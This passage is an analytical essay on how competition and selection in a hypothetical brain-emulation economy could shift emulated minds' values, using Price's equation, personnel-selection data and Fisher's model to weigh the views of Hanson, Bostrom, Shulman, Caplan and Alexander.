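# How far competition could change the values of emulated minds: strength, speed and limits

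## What an emulation economy is and how selection would act in it

A brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces the signal processing of one particular human brain. Engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to record the features and connections of its cells, then run a computer model in which each cell handles signals as the original did. A good enough model would respond to what it saw and heard much as the scanned person would have, so it could talk, learn and hold a job. The economist Robin Hanson, interviewed by John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, compared the process to running an old program inside an emulator on a new computer, which works even if nobody understands the program. Nobody has built an em yet, and Hanson said three technologies are still missing: cheap enough computers, detailed enough scans, and models of how every type of brain cell processes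 signals.

People who write about ems are interested in them mainly because they can be copied. An employer could run a million copies of one worker and none of another, so the mix of minds in the workforce could change far faster than any human population ever has. Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman all expect this to put pressure on values, which here include preferences and desires as well as moral convictions. They disagree about how much values would change.

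### Copying, saving and speed

Anyone with spare hardware can load an em's current state onto it. This creates a second em with the same memories, skills and habits, and the two grow apart as their experiences differ. All the copies descended from one original human form a clan. Because an em's state is data, an operator can also save it and later restart the em from that point. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that ems could afford to archive a copy at least every five minutes of subjective time (time as the em experiences it). A template is a scanned human, or a saved state of one after training, that employers copy to make workers.

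People work badly when they are tired, bored or distracted, and not at all when asleep. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, pointed out that an employer could save an em at its best, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under about an hour. Hanson, who calls these short-lived copies "spurs", estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Whatever a copy learns is lost if it ends at the close of the working day, but Hanson still expects such copies to do most of the work.

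Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, over a range from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. He takes a thousand times human speed as typical. At that speed, a subjective day lasts 86 seconds and a subjective year lasts a little under nine hours.

### Hanson's baseline

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, illustrates the economics of copying with a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. As long as wages for contract law exceed that minimum plus the cost of a machine to run on, someone can profit by making another copy of her, with borrowed money if necessary. Copying stops when wages fall to that level. By then, many other contract lawyers have lost their work, and a large fraction of those still practising are her copies. A few ems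 willing to be copied on these terms are enough to produce this result, provided there are too many of them to collude over pay.

*The Age of Em* estimates that once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful brain edits, almost all wages would fall to within roughly four times the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. Brain edits, which Hanson calls "tweaks", are crude changes to an emulation's settings or parts that its copies inherit. He told Gizmodo that the wage would cover the hardware, the cost of training split among the trained copies, and whatever extra payoff it takes to bring a second productive em into the competition. The thousand most productive clans would earn most of the wages, but that number is uncertain because Hanson told Horgan that most ems would descend from "a few hundred humans". Ems would work perhaps 12 hours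 of each subjective day.

The economy doubles about every month, or faster. Hanson bases an estimate of a few weeks on how long factories now take to produce their own mass and on the trend in growth rates across earlier eras. A typical em, running at a thousand times human speed, would experience a month as 83 years, so this growth would feel slow to it. The era might last only a year or two in calendar time.

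All of this assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and brains so poorly understood that nobody can reorganise them beyond the edits. It also assumes that ems arrive well before other software reaches human ability. That was a guess made in 2016, and it looks much less likely to be right ten years later. Hanson says the scenario is worth a book if it has at least a one percent chance of happening.

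### Bostrom's two scenarios and Hanson's answer

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition could remove what people value while the economy grows richer and more complex.

In one scenario, selection favors outsourcing. Researchers learn to isolate single functions of an emulated mind (an em), such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules taken from different minds. Modules that fit a common standard cooperate better and earn more, so standards spread. An em that insists on doing its own arithmetic loses ground to ems that buy the function. Eventually ems outsource even the decisions about their personal lives, leaving a highly productive network of parts with, possibly, nobody in it whose welfare matters. Bostrom conceded that the parts might work best in bundles of roughly human size, because a language module may have to fit the executive module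 it serves, but he saw no compelling reason to be confident of that.

In the other scenario, all work and no fun, minds stay whole and conscious, but the ems that spread do nothing except intense, repetitive work. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but they might give ems no such advantage. Bostrom doubted that play would last as a display of ability, as the peacock's tail does, and gave three reasons. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, whereas ems reproduce by copying. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly can prove its qualities more easily than a performance can. And many extravagant displays, such as the destruction of property at a potlatch, have little value in themselves. Bostrom was arguing against the confidence that evolution, left alone, leads somewhere good, and did not claim that either scenario would happen.

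Hanson expects much less change. In his book, the complexity of the brain's design limits how far anyone can change it, so ems probably keep all the major human capacities but lose some of the inclination towards things such as art, sex or parenting. Ems inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", as he put it to Horgan, so they have mostly the same desires as humans, including those that no longer serve a function.

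The human range is wide, though, and ems could all fall within it yet still live lives of mostly work and little fun. A critical review on Econlib (2016) asked why ems would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson often reasons that ems will do X because people do X, but that inference is weaker if employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked and very unusual sample of people.

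Some of the disagreement is about timing. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would be over once engineers could modify minds substantially, or merge copies and split off parts of minds. Outsourcing begins at about that point. The two positions do conflict over all work and no fun, which could begin with the first scans. Deciding between them requires knowing how far the best workers already differ from other people in a given value, and whether edits or training can produce minds that differ more. The blogger Scott Alexander's objection to Hanson depends on the edits. It also matters whether employers gain anything when the value is missing, and how long the process runs.

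### What selection needs

Selection changes a population when its members vary in a trait, their successors inherit it, and it correlates with success. Ems would clearly vary. Bostrom thought it safe to assume that some people alive today would upload, copy themselves many times and happily give up leisure if that helped them to multiply.

Ems inherit traits much more exactly than children do, because a copy starts out identical to its original. Operators could remove almost all copying errors by checking each copy, although learning, growth and enhancement would still produce new variants. Shulman went further, arguing that values have no time to change if an employer replaces each working copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that this reduces innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks cannot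 easily merge what they have learned into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Employers therefore have a reason to let some templates keep learning, which can also change the templates' values.

The link to success is the condition one cannot take for granted. It depends on the value and on the job.

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found an exact way to keep account of all this. In the form given by Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it is

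$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is the amount of the trait that a given type has, and $\bar{z}$ is the population's average. The type's relative fitness, $w$, is the factor by which its share of the population grows, so $w$ averages 1. $\Delta z$ is the difference between a type and its own successors. In words: the average changes because types with more of the trait do better or worse than others (the covariance, which Gardner calls selection), and because lineages change internally, with each lineage counted according to its success (transmission). Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes the same thing with shares, where $q_i$ is the share of type $i$ before, $q_i'$ its share after, and $\Delta q_i$ the difference:

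$$\Delta \bar{z} = \sum_i \Delta q_i\, z_i + \sum_i q_i'\, \Delta z_i$$

This version is easier to use for clans. In an example with two clans and invented numbers, the trait is how much leisure a typical member wants. Over one doubling of the economy, employers expand clan B faster than clan A, and B's trainers also find a way to make its members want less leisure.

| | Clan A | Clan B |
|---|---|---|
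| Leisure wanted before (hours per subjective day) | 4 | 2 |
| Share of all work before | 50% | 50% |
| Growth over one doubling | ×1.6 | ×2.4 |
| Relative fitness $w$ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Share of all work after | 40% | 60% |
| Leisure wanted after | 4 | 1.5 |

The selection term is −0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.2 hours. The transmission term is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3 hours. Together they lower the average from 3 hours to 2.5, and retraining accounts for more of the drop than hiring does.

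If nobody retrains clan B and the same growth rates continue for ten doublings, B ends up with 98% of the work and the average falls to 2.03 hours. The average can never fall below 2, because selection among existing types cannot move it past the most extreme one. Any further change has to come from transmission or new types. Hanson described this sequence in 1994. The few initial uploads with the most extreme values soon dominate, and from then on values change only as fast as they can drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. So the dispute between Bostrom and Hanson depends on the distance to the most extreme person whom employers would want to copy, and on the size of the transmission term once selection has reached that limit.

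Several critics of the equation call it a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom Frank and Gardner both discuss, compared it to the footballer's advice to score more goals than the other team. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing but values it as a definition of selection that also applies outside biology. Frank adds that the general form lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds, which is why the ten doublings above had to assume constant growth rates. The equation can therefore separate the causes of change among ems, but the growth rates and the changes within clans have to be found some other way.

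### Selection through hiring and selection through ownership

The shares in the equation can be shares of the work done or shares of wealth, and the two can change at very different speeds.

Selection through hiring occurs when employers run more copies of some minds than of others, which changes the mix of minds. If short-lived copies do most of the work, an employer chooses which template to run each subjective day. When a rival template does the same job 10% more cheaply, the employer can replace the whole workforce by the next subjective day, which at typical speed is a minute and a half away. The delays come earlier, when a template is trained for the job. Shulman noted that where wages barely cover the hardware, even a modest edge in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for the machines they run on.

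Selection through ownership occurs when owners who save and earn more than others come to hold a larger share of wealth, and it goes only as fast as wealth compounds. Suppose one owner's fortune doubles each time the economy does, while a second owner, who spends more on pleasures, grows only 1.8 times richer in the same period. If they start equal, the first will be ten times as rich as the second after about 22 doublings. With monthly doublings, that is nearly two years, about as long as the whole era.

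Employers and capital markets also reward different things. In Hanson's 1994 account, falling wages select capable people who will work for little and who value life even when it is hard. In the long run, he expected selection to favour the lineages with the best financial return, counting money spent on copies, skills and leisure as investment. Ems who copied themselves for company would become numerous for a while and then be outcompeted, and those too reluctant to copy themselves would hold less of the wealth. Leisure would survive to the extent that it raised later productivity enough to cover its cost.

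A clan could therefore lose every job and go on living off its capital. Bostrom similarly distinguished creatures that lose their resources and die out from creatures that survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller share of the population and own an ever smaller share of its wealth. He considered even the milder outcome a disaster, because the resources they failed to get would go to purposes that nobody values. He also doubted that their property would stay safe. The milder outcome is still far from extinction, and an estimate of how far a value would shrink means little unless it is clear whether it refers to a share of work or of wealth.

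An estimate of how far any one value would change can start with the few people whom employers choose to copy, then account for brain edits, the intensity of the market's selection and the number of rounds. Selection affects the value only if employers can see it or if it is correlated with skills they select for. Chance and the decay of unused traits can also change a value without selection. Changing conditions may keep the process from ever reaching equilibrium (Bostrom thinks humans are out of equilibrium even now). Slack, the resources that a mind or an owner can spend on things that do not help it compete, protects some of the values that remain.

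## Estimate the change made by choosing a few people to copy

Hanson expects about 1,000 clans to earn most of the wages. Some eight billion people are alive today, so if each clan descends from one of them, employers will have chosen about one person in eight million before any em starts work. For many values, this choice is probably the largest single step in selection. Animal breeders and personnel psychologists have long used a simple formula that can estimate its size.

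### How far the average moves

Suppose employers could rank everyone by productivity and copied only the top 1,000, in equal numbers. If productivity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the lowest-ranked of the 1,000 would be 5.16 standard deviations above the human average, and the group's average would be 5.34 above it. The second figure is the selection intensity, $i$, which is the number of standard deviations by which the average of those chosen exceeds the average of all candidates.

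Employers in this example ignore values altogether. The amount of leisure people want, for instance, changes only to the extent that it correlates with productivity. Let $y$ be a person's productivity and $z$ the strength of the value, both in standard deviations from the human average, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. If the two are jointly normal, then

$$z = r\,y + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;e$$

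where $e$ stands for everything that affects the value and has nothing to do with productivity. Ranking people by $y$ leaves the average of $e$ at zero, while the average of $y$ among the chosen is $i$. The average value therefore shifts by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = i\,r$$

The change made by choosing whom to copy is the covariance term in Price's equation. Each person chosen has a relative fitness of 8 million, and everyone else has a relative fitness of zero. The transmission term is zero because a faithful scan doesn't change a person's values.

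If a value's correlation with productivity is 0.2, selection raises the value's average strength by 1.07 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.05 raises it by 0.27. Negative correlations of the same sizes weaken the value by the same amounts. A value unrelated to productivity changes only by chance, depending on who is scanned.

A shift of 1.07 would put the average em at about the 86th percentile of humans. Ems would still vary a great deal, because the variance of the value among the chosen, as a fraction of its variance among humans, is

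$$1 - r^2\, i\,(i - x)$$

where $x$ is the cut-off of 5.16. The product $i(i-x)$ comes to about 0.97, so the chosen are nearly all alike in productivity. At a correlation of 0.2, however, about 96% of the variance in the value survives. Roughly 14% of the chosen would have less of the value than the average human has. The change is easier to notice at the extremes, since people more than two standard deviations above average make up 2% of humans and would make up 17% of the chosen.

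Personnel psychologists use the same algebra to calculate how much hiring on one trait narrows the range of another. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, checked it against a simulation of a million cases. They found that if the two traits correlate at 0.5 or less and employers hire more than a tenth of applicants, the second trait keeps at least 90% of its standard deviation. Choosing one in eight million is much stricter, but by the same equations the second trait still keeps 87% of its standard deviation at a correlation of 0.5.

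Hanson believes that a few hundred to a thousand people would supply all the variety in values and productivity that the em economy needs, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book. The 96% figure supports him for values that many people hold. A conviction that only one person in a million holds would probably be missing from so small a group, unless very productive people hold it unusually often.

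The number of people scanned makes little difference to the intensity. Choosing 300 instead of 1,000 raises it only from 5.34 to 5.55. The number of candidates can matter more. The first scans would destroy the brain, and Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, expects the people scanned to be volunteers with high incomes at the peak of their careers. If ten million such people volunteered, choosing 1,000 of them would lower the intensity to 3.96, and a correlation of 0.2 would then move the average by 0.79 standard deviations. The total change would also include any existing difference between people who volunteer for a destructive scan and everyone else, which could be large.

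### What correlates with performance today

Research on hiring is the best place to start for measured values of $r$. Psychologists have run thousands of studies comparing test scores with current or later ratings of job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain why earlier summaries of these studies overstated many of the correlations. Employers hire only some applicants, which narrows the range of scores and makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Researchers corrected for this, but they used a correction suited to studies of applicants even for studies of existing staff, where the narrowing is usually slight. About 80% of the studies were of existing staff.

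The revised correlation for conscientiousness is 0.21, down from 0.31. The correlation for general mental ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and is 0.23 in newer data, although some psychologists think the revision went too far. The table uses the revised figures for personality and interests, with an intensity of 5.34.

| Trait | Average correlation with job performance | One setting in ten falls below | Shift from choosing 1,000 in 8 billion (standard deviations) |
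|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | 0.24 | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.59 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.53 |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| Openness to experience | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.32 |

Mental ability would rise by 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations, depending on which estimate is right.

Most of these traits are not values. Interests come closest, since they concern the kinds of work people like. If a value is linked to performance only through one of these traits, it would shift less than the trait. For example, a value that correlates at 0.4 with conscientiousness would correlate at about 0.08 with performance and shift by 0.45 standard deviations.

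The wording of a questionnaire also matters. When the questions are about behaviour at work instead of behaviour in general, the correlation rises to 0.25 for conscientiousness, 0.21 for extraversion and 0.23 for emotional stability. This raises the estimated shift in emotional stability from 0.48 to 1.23. Two reasonable ways of measuring the same trait can therefore give estimates that differ by more than a factor of two, and an estimate for any particular value is unlikely to be more precise than that.

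### Where the estimate could go wrong

Nobody has measured these correlations five standard deviations above the average, and a study of a few hundred workers will usually include no one more than about three above it. If a value rises with productivity among ordinary workers but levels off beyond two standard deviations, a correlation of 0.2 would produce a shift of about 0.4 instead of 1.07. The relationship could also get steeper if exceptional output takes exceptional devotion to work. Hanson describes ems as about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Research on the values of such people would be a better guide than extrapolation from ordinary employees.

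Employers also have to choose on imperfect evidence. The best single predictor in the revised list, the structured interview, correlates at only 0.42 with performance. Sackett and colleagues calculated that combinations of one to five common predictors correlate with performance at 0.47 on average. If an employer's forecast correlates at 0.5 with true productivity, and its errors are unrelated to the value, all the shifts above are halved. A long work record should be a much better predictor than that for people at the peak of their careers. Hanson expects later scans to be of young people, who learn more easily but have no such record. Employers can find out how good a scanned person is by putting copies to work, but they can't assess people they never scanned this way.

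There is a smaller error in the other direction. The published correlations are corrected for measurement error in the performance ratings but not in the personality tests, so the traits themselves probably correlate with performance somewhat more strongly than the test scores do.

Jobs also differ in the traits they reward. The table's third column shows that every trait except conscientiousness has a correlation below zero in at least a tenth of settings. In a doctoral dissertation, Wilmot grouped the usual five personality traits into two broader ones. Stability, which covers conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, was the best predictor of counterproductive behaviour. Plasticity, which covers extraversion and openness, was the best predictor of leadership. Employers who want reliable clerks would therefore scan different people from those who want managers.

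Selecting for different values in different jobs could make ems more varied than humans. Suppose a value has a correlation of 0.3 with productivity in half of all em jobs and −0.1 in the other half. If the selection intensity is the same in both, ems in the first half would average 1.6 standard deviations above the human mean, and ems in the second half 0.5 below it. The average over all ems would rise by only about 0.5, but the variance would be roughly twice that among humans. An estimate of the average change for the whole workforce can therefore miss large and opposite changes in particular occupations.

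### Why further sorting adds little

Suppose the market then eliminates all but the most productive of the 1,000 clans. The most productive of eight billion people would probably be about 6.4 standard deviations above average, only 1.1 above the average of the 1,000. At a correlation of 0.2, this second step would be expected to move the value by another 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 for the first. The second step has a smaller effect because the 1,000 people employers chose to copy already differ little in productivity.

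Sorting could raise the average further if em jobs rewarded the value itself. Among 1,000 people who average 1.07 and vary nearly as much as humans do, the highest would be at about 4.2. If employers ended up copying only that person, the average would rise to 4.2 and stop there, as with the two clans in the earlier example.

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen demonstrated this limit with beans in *On Heredity in Populations and in Pure Lines* (1903) and in later work. Bean flowers fertilise themselves, so the descendants of a single plant are almost identical genetically. Johannsen called such a family a pure line, and he raised 19 of them from a commercial variety. Their average seed weights ranged from about 350 to 640 milligrams. Selection worked in the mixed crop because heavier beans tended to come from heavier lines and to have heavier offspring.

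Selection within a line had no effect. For six seasons Johannsen separately planted the lightest and heaviest beans of one line. In the last season the light parents averaged about 560 milligrams and their offspring about 690, while the heavy parents averaged about 810 and their offspring about 680. The beans in a line differed in weight because of growing conditions, and they did not pass those differences on.

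A clan behaves like a pure line if employers keep making its working copies from one saved state, as Shulman suggested. The comparison fails once they save new templates, because a saved em keeps all the effects of its experience, while a bean does not pass on the effects of good soil. Hanson expects employers to want trainees who vary a lot in productivity and finished workers who hardly vary. A trainer could put many copies of one young em through different courses, save the best and copy only that one. This selection within a clan would work because copies inherit what the trainee learned, along with any change in what it wants. Employers could also scan more people. Selection therefore stalls only while both the templates and the list of scanned people stay fixed.

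### Hanson's list of expected traits

Hanson used published correlates of productivity to forecast what the chosen people would be like. He expects ems to tend to be married, religious, smart, gritty, mindful, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, and to rise early.

The revised correlations match his view of the direction for every item they cover, but the sizes differ widely. Ems would be far more conscientious than humans but only somewhat more agreeable. Some items, such as marriage, need more care, because a scan copies whatever disposition made the person likely to marry, but not the marriage itself. If married people are more productive because their spouses support them, an employer who copies only one of the couple loses that benefit.

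Hanson also expects most ems to have a subjective age of 50 or more, because he thinks productivity peaks at about that age. Older people are on average more trusting, composed, agreeable, conscientious and open, and they lie less and commit fewer crimes. This age difference would change the average em even if employers picked people at random, so its effect should be added to the shifts in the table.

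### Would employers copy the most docile people?

Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, wrote the critical review on Econlib. He objects that employers would choose "robot-like" people. In *Robin's Turing Test* he argues that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones, because their owners need not spend anything on frightening them into obedience. He expects most humans to feel little sympathy for ems and to decide out of self-interest which brains to copy, so a large majority of ems would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". In *Hanson's Predictions* he adds that ems would identify with their owners' interests, rarely disagree, and be upset by doing a bad job for their owners but not by events in their own lives.

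Many other predictions about ems depend on the size of this change. Caplan checked five random pages of *The Age of Em*, and in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* Hanson counted 19 claims on them that could be scored. Caplan rejected 12 of the claims, six of them because he thinks ems would be robot-like.

Hanson mainly answers that both of them expect the market to select the most productive minds, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He had drawn on dozens of articles about what correlates with productivity, and found no claim in them that robot-like workers do best. He had also argued, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, that breaks make even well-motivated workers more productive, that a wandering mind finds hidden problems, and that people who attend only to their task often lose out to people who build relationships with colleagues. He found that psychologists using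 the standard five-trait model treat docility as part of passivity. Passive people tend above all to be neurotic, and also to be agreeable and less open to experience. Of these traits, only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs.

The table allows a rough estimate of this. Suppose docility correlates at 0.4 with neuroticism, 0.3 with agreeableness and −0.2 with openness (the sizes are invented; Hanson gives only the directions), and has no other link to performance. If the three traits are independent, docility correlates at about −0.02 with performance, and the average em would be 0.1 standard deviations *less* docile than the average human.

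Caplan replies that the research covers only workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit and worked in fear of execution, yet they built the bomb quickly. This is a fair objection to the calculation above, since an owner who has to pay for guards and punishment has a reason to value docility that an ordinary employer does not. Hanson looked at slave prices in the American South and found no data on docility itself. He did find that buyers paid more for slaves guaranteed not to run away, which looks like a premium for something close to docility.

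Suppose docility and productivity are uncorrelated, and the owner ranks people by a weighted sum of the two. For the average em to be three standard deviations more docile than the average human, docility must have a correlation of 0.56 with that sum. The owner would therefore have to value one standard deviation of docility about two thirds as much as one standard deviation of productivity, and would get workers 0.9 standard deviations less productive than the best available.

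A smaller shift reduces productivity much less. One standard deviation of extra docility lowers it by only 0.1 standard deviations, and two lower it by 0.4. Owners with even a mild preference for obedient workers would probably choose the first standard deviation, making ems noticeably more compliant than people are now. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson allows that ems may be "somewhat more submissive and workaholic" than today's workers, and points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably human.

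Selecting for the third standard deviation is profitable only if disobedience is expensive. Hanson doubts it would be. When wages barely cover the hardware, owning a worker is only slightly more profitable than hiring one, and he thinks most em jobs would be too complex to run by threats. Caplan thinks owners who can test dozens of copies will know exactly what each em can do, and that threats work well when owners know this. Neither has evidence from a labour market like this one.

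Even if Caplan is right about docility, it does not follow that ems would have hardly any human personality. At a correlation of 0.56, about 70% of the human variance in docility remains, and values unrelated to docility or productivity do not change. Every em would also be a copy of someone who had lived a human life, and even very obedient people have friends, opinions and favourite songs. Removing most of that personality would take training or edits to the brain.

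## Estimate what crude brain edits add

Once employers have selected among the scanned people, selecting again changes values very little. Further change needs new variation, which in an em economy can come from engineers editing minds or from experience altering them. In Price's equation, both belong to the transmission term because they make a clan's new templates differ from its old ones. An edit could also produce a mind unlike any human who ever lived, which selecting among existing people cannot do.

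### Hanson's thousand edits

Hanson's figure of about 1,000 useful edits comes from his argument about falling wages, and it isn't an upper limit. Employers would choose among the edits, and many might suit only certain jobs or brains, so the figure doesn't mean that every em would carry all 1,000.

*Variations*, a chapter of Hanson's book, describes engineers finding many brain edits in an initial burst of exploration. After that, new edits come slowly and perhaps add little value. If so, most of the change due to edits would come early in the era.

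In a later essay, *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson explains why he expects so little. A programmer who needs a new function usually writes a new module with few connections to the rest of the system. Evolution had to fit new functions in by reorganising what was already there, because brain tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy, and because evolution never separated software from hardware. The result is well integrated but tangled, with dense connections throughout. It also withstands local damage, perhaps because it is highly redundant. An engineer editing it should expect many small changes to have no noticeable effect and the rest to have several effects at once.

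Rafal Smigrodzki disputed this on the Extropy mailing list, a forum for futurists. He said that brains are modular, that they organise themselves from a small number of principles, and that scientific disciplines already describe them. He noted that a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compared the engineer's task to working out a generic financial program from the machine code of dozens of old ones, without their source code. He said the limb example does not show that brains are any more modular than most software.

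Hanson expects minds to change at least somewhat. Engineers might enlarge or shrink particular brain regions, and he expects the most entrenched features to last longest: those that support social interaction, embody shared standards, or are common to most mammals.

### Alexander's case that crude edits are enough

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), a review of *The Age of Em*, argues that engineers could edit ems even if they don't understand the brain well enough to design a new one. Many edits would work like psychiatric drugs but better, because an em has no body to suffer side effects and an engineer could apply a drug's action to one small region. Research would also speed up, because scientists could run randomised trials on thousands of copies of the same person and reload any that died.

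Alexander's first example is sexual desire. Hanson had written that ems might suppress it with edits resembling castration, perhaps with a switch to turn it back on. Alexander, a psychiatrist, points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine) already suppresses sexual desire, and he expects the edit "about ten minutes after the advent of the Age of Em".

He then argues that employers would have every reason to keep the whole workforce on an improved version of Adderall. The main reasons not to take Adderall every day are addiction and damage to health, and neither matters much to a mind that an operator can restore from a backup. If an em's thoughts drifted from its contracts to philosophy, its employer would raise the dose instead of firing it.

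The most drastic edit is control of the brain's reward system. Ems who controlled their own could have all the pleasure they wanted without any leisure. If their bosses controlled it, ems might never want to think about anything but the task in front of them. Hanson doubts that slavery would be profitable, but this doesn't reassure Alexander, who thinks slavery is milder than having someone else control what you find rewarding. He also doesn't expect public disgust to stop employers, since they need only copy the 1% of people who don't object. He sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world that makes full use of such edits and an economy with no people in it.

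Hanson replied that Alexander has too little respect for how useful human behaviour is. Mental functions exist because they helped our ancestors to compete, so Hanson thinks it makes more sense to repair, reform and repurpose them than to discard them and start again. Love and sex, for instance, help people to form and keep relationships, which help them at work. Hanson added that Alexander himself has a demanding job and also writes long essays, and would probably get no more done if drugs made him forget sex and think only about the next task. But Hanson limited his claim to the early em era and offered no assurances about the long term.

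Both men expect employers to adopt whatever raises output, but they disagree about whether removing a drive or a distraction would raise it. Employers could find out by trying such edits.

### Edit, test, keep the best

Shulman described how an engineer might make thousands or millions of copies of one em and alter each copy's software to mimic a drug, a piece of neurosurgery or a genetic change. The copies would then do test work, and the engineer would keep the best performers as templates for the next round and delete the others to free the hardware. Shulman expected most alterations to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so the search depends on being able to delete failures easily. Some alterations would work only in the em they were tested on, while others would also work in unrelated minds.

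Searching for useful edits would be expensive, and a rival could pirate the improved em and benefit without paying for the search. Shulman thought patents would be hard to enforce. He expected the best-placed investors to be groups of copies with the same stable values, whose members would not undercut one another. But the potential return is large. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply worked out that researchers who charged 5% of wages for an edit could collect 5% of a whole industry's wages until someone found a better edit.

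Competition could also make employers less careful. Shulman thought that firms close to the subsistence line might have to adopt an alteration that raised output, even if it carried some risk of causing insanity or changing values.

Engineers could run the same loop without a theory of what to change, using an evolutionary algorithm that alters uploads at random, scores them on something like general intelligence, and breeds from the highest scorers. Advocates hope the improved minds would soon be clever enough to redesign the process so that it disturbed values less, and they suggest long gaps between rounds to give them time. One objection is that random changes to a brain nearly always make it worse, though advocates answer that people can live fairly normal lives after losing a hemisphere. The process would also create many broken minds, so the people willing to run it on copies of themselves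 would tend to be those least worried about doing such harm. Scoring would be slow because each mind needs time to attempt hard problems. Slow, careful rounds would protect values only if nobody else were running fast ones, which would take strict regulation or a monopoly.

### How often would a random edit help?

Ronald Fisher's *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) contains a simple model of random changes to a complicated organism. The model represents the organism as a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, one for each trait, and the best possible design as another point at a distance $d$. A mutation moves the organism a distance $r$ in a random direction and helps if the organism ends up closer to the best design.

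If $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of the move and the direction of the best design, the new squared distance is

$$d^2 + r^2 - 2dr\cos\theta$$

The mutation therefore helps when $\cos\theta$ is greater than $r/2d$. With many dimensions, a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to the one that matters. For large $n$, $\cos\theta$ approximately follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the chance that a mutation helps is

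$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2d}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an em, the best design is the mind that would be most productive in a given job, and the mutation is a random edit.

At $r/d = 0.2$, the value in brackets for an edit that touches 25 traits is $0.2 \times 5 / 2 = 0.5$, which gives the edit a 31% chance of helping. If the edit touches 400 traits, the value is $0.2 \times 20 / 2 = 2$, and the chance falls to about 2%.

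| Size of edit ($r/d$) | Chance of helping, 25 traits | Chance of helping, 400 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 11% | less than one in a million |

Fisher compared this to focusing a microscope. A tiny random turn of the adjustment has an almost even chance of sharpening the image, and a large one almost always blurs it.

These terms cover much of the argument about edits. Hanson sees the brain as tangled, so that an edit anywhere disturbs many traits and $n$ is large, while Smigrodzki sees it as modular, which makes $n$ small. Alexander's targeted drugs reduce $r$. An elite worker starts with a smaller $d$ than an ordinary one, so the same edit is more likely to harm the elite worker. But no human brain evolved for em work, so even the best people may be some way from the ideal mind for it.

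Shulman's procedure would work even if any single random edit were unlikely to help. With 400 traits and edits of size 0.2, the best of a thousand random edits would bring an em about 1% closer to the best design, and the best of a million about 3%. If engineers tested a million edits per round and always chose the ideal edit size, they would halve the em's distance from the best design in about 23 rounds. This assumes that their tests always identify the best edit. Engineers can make tests more accurate by running identical copies of an edited mind on the same task as often as necessary.

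The model treats edits as random, whereas real engineers would start with existing knowledge from psychiatry and neurology. It also assumes that all traits matter equally, that the best design never changes, and that no edit changes the effect of another. Its dimensions include only traits that affect productivity, so the formula misses changes of any size to values that make no difference to the work.

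### What drugs and electrodes do to people now

Doctors have made crude changes to working brains for decades, and some trials measured drives and values. The results give a rough idea of what a single edit might do.

Antidepressants such as paroxetine, which act on the brain chemical serotonin, change personality as well as mood. *Personality Change During Depression Treatment* (Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial that randomly assigned 240 depressed adults to paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. The placebo group became much less depressed, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 standard deviations. Among patients whose depression improved equally, those on paroxetine changed 6.8 times as much in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion as those on placebo. This suggests that neuroticism fell by around one standard deviation on paroxetine. These patients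 were ill and probably had more room to change than healthy people would.

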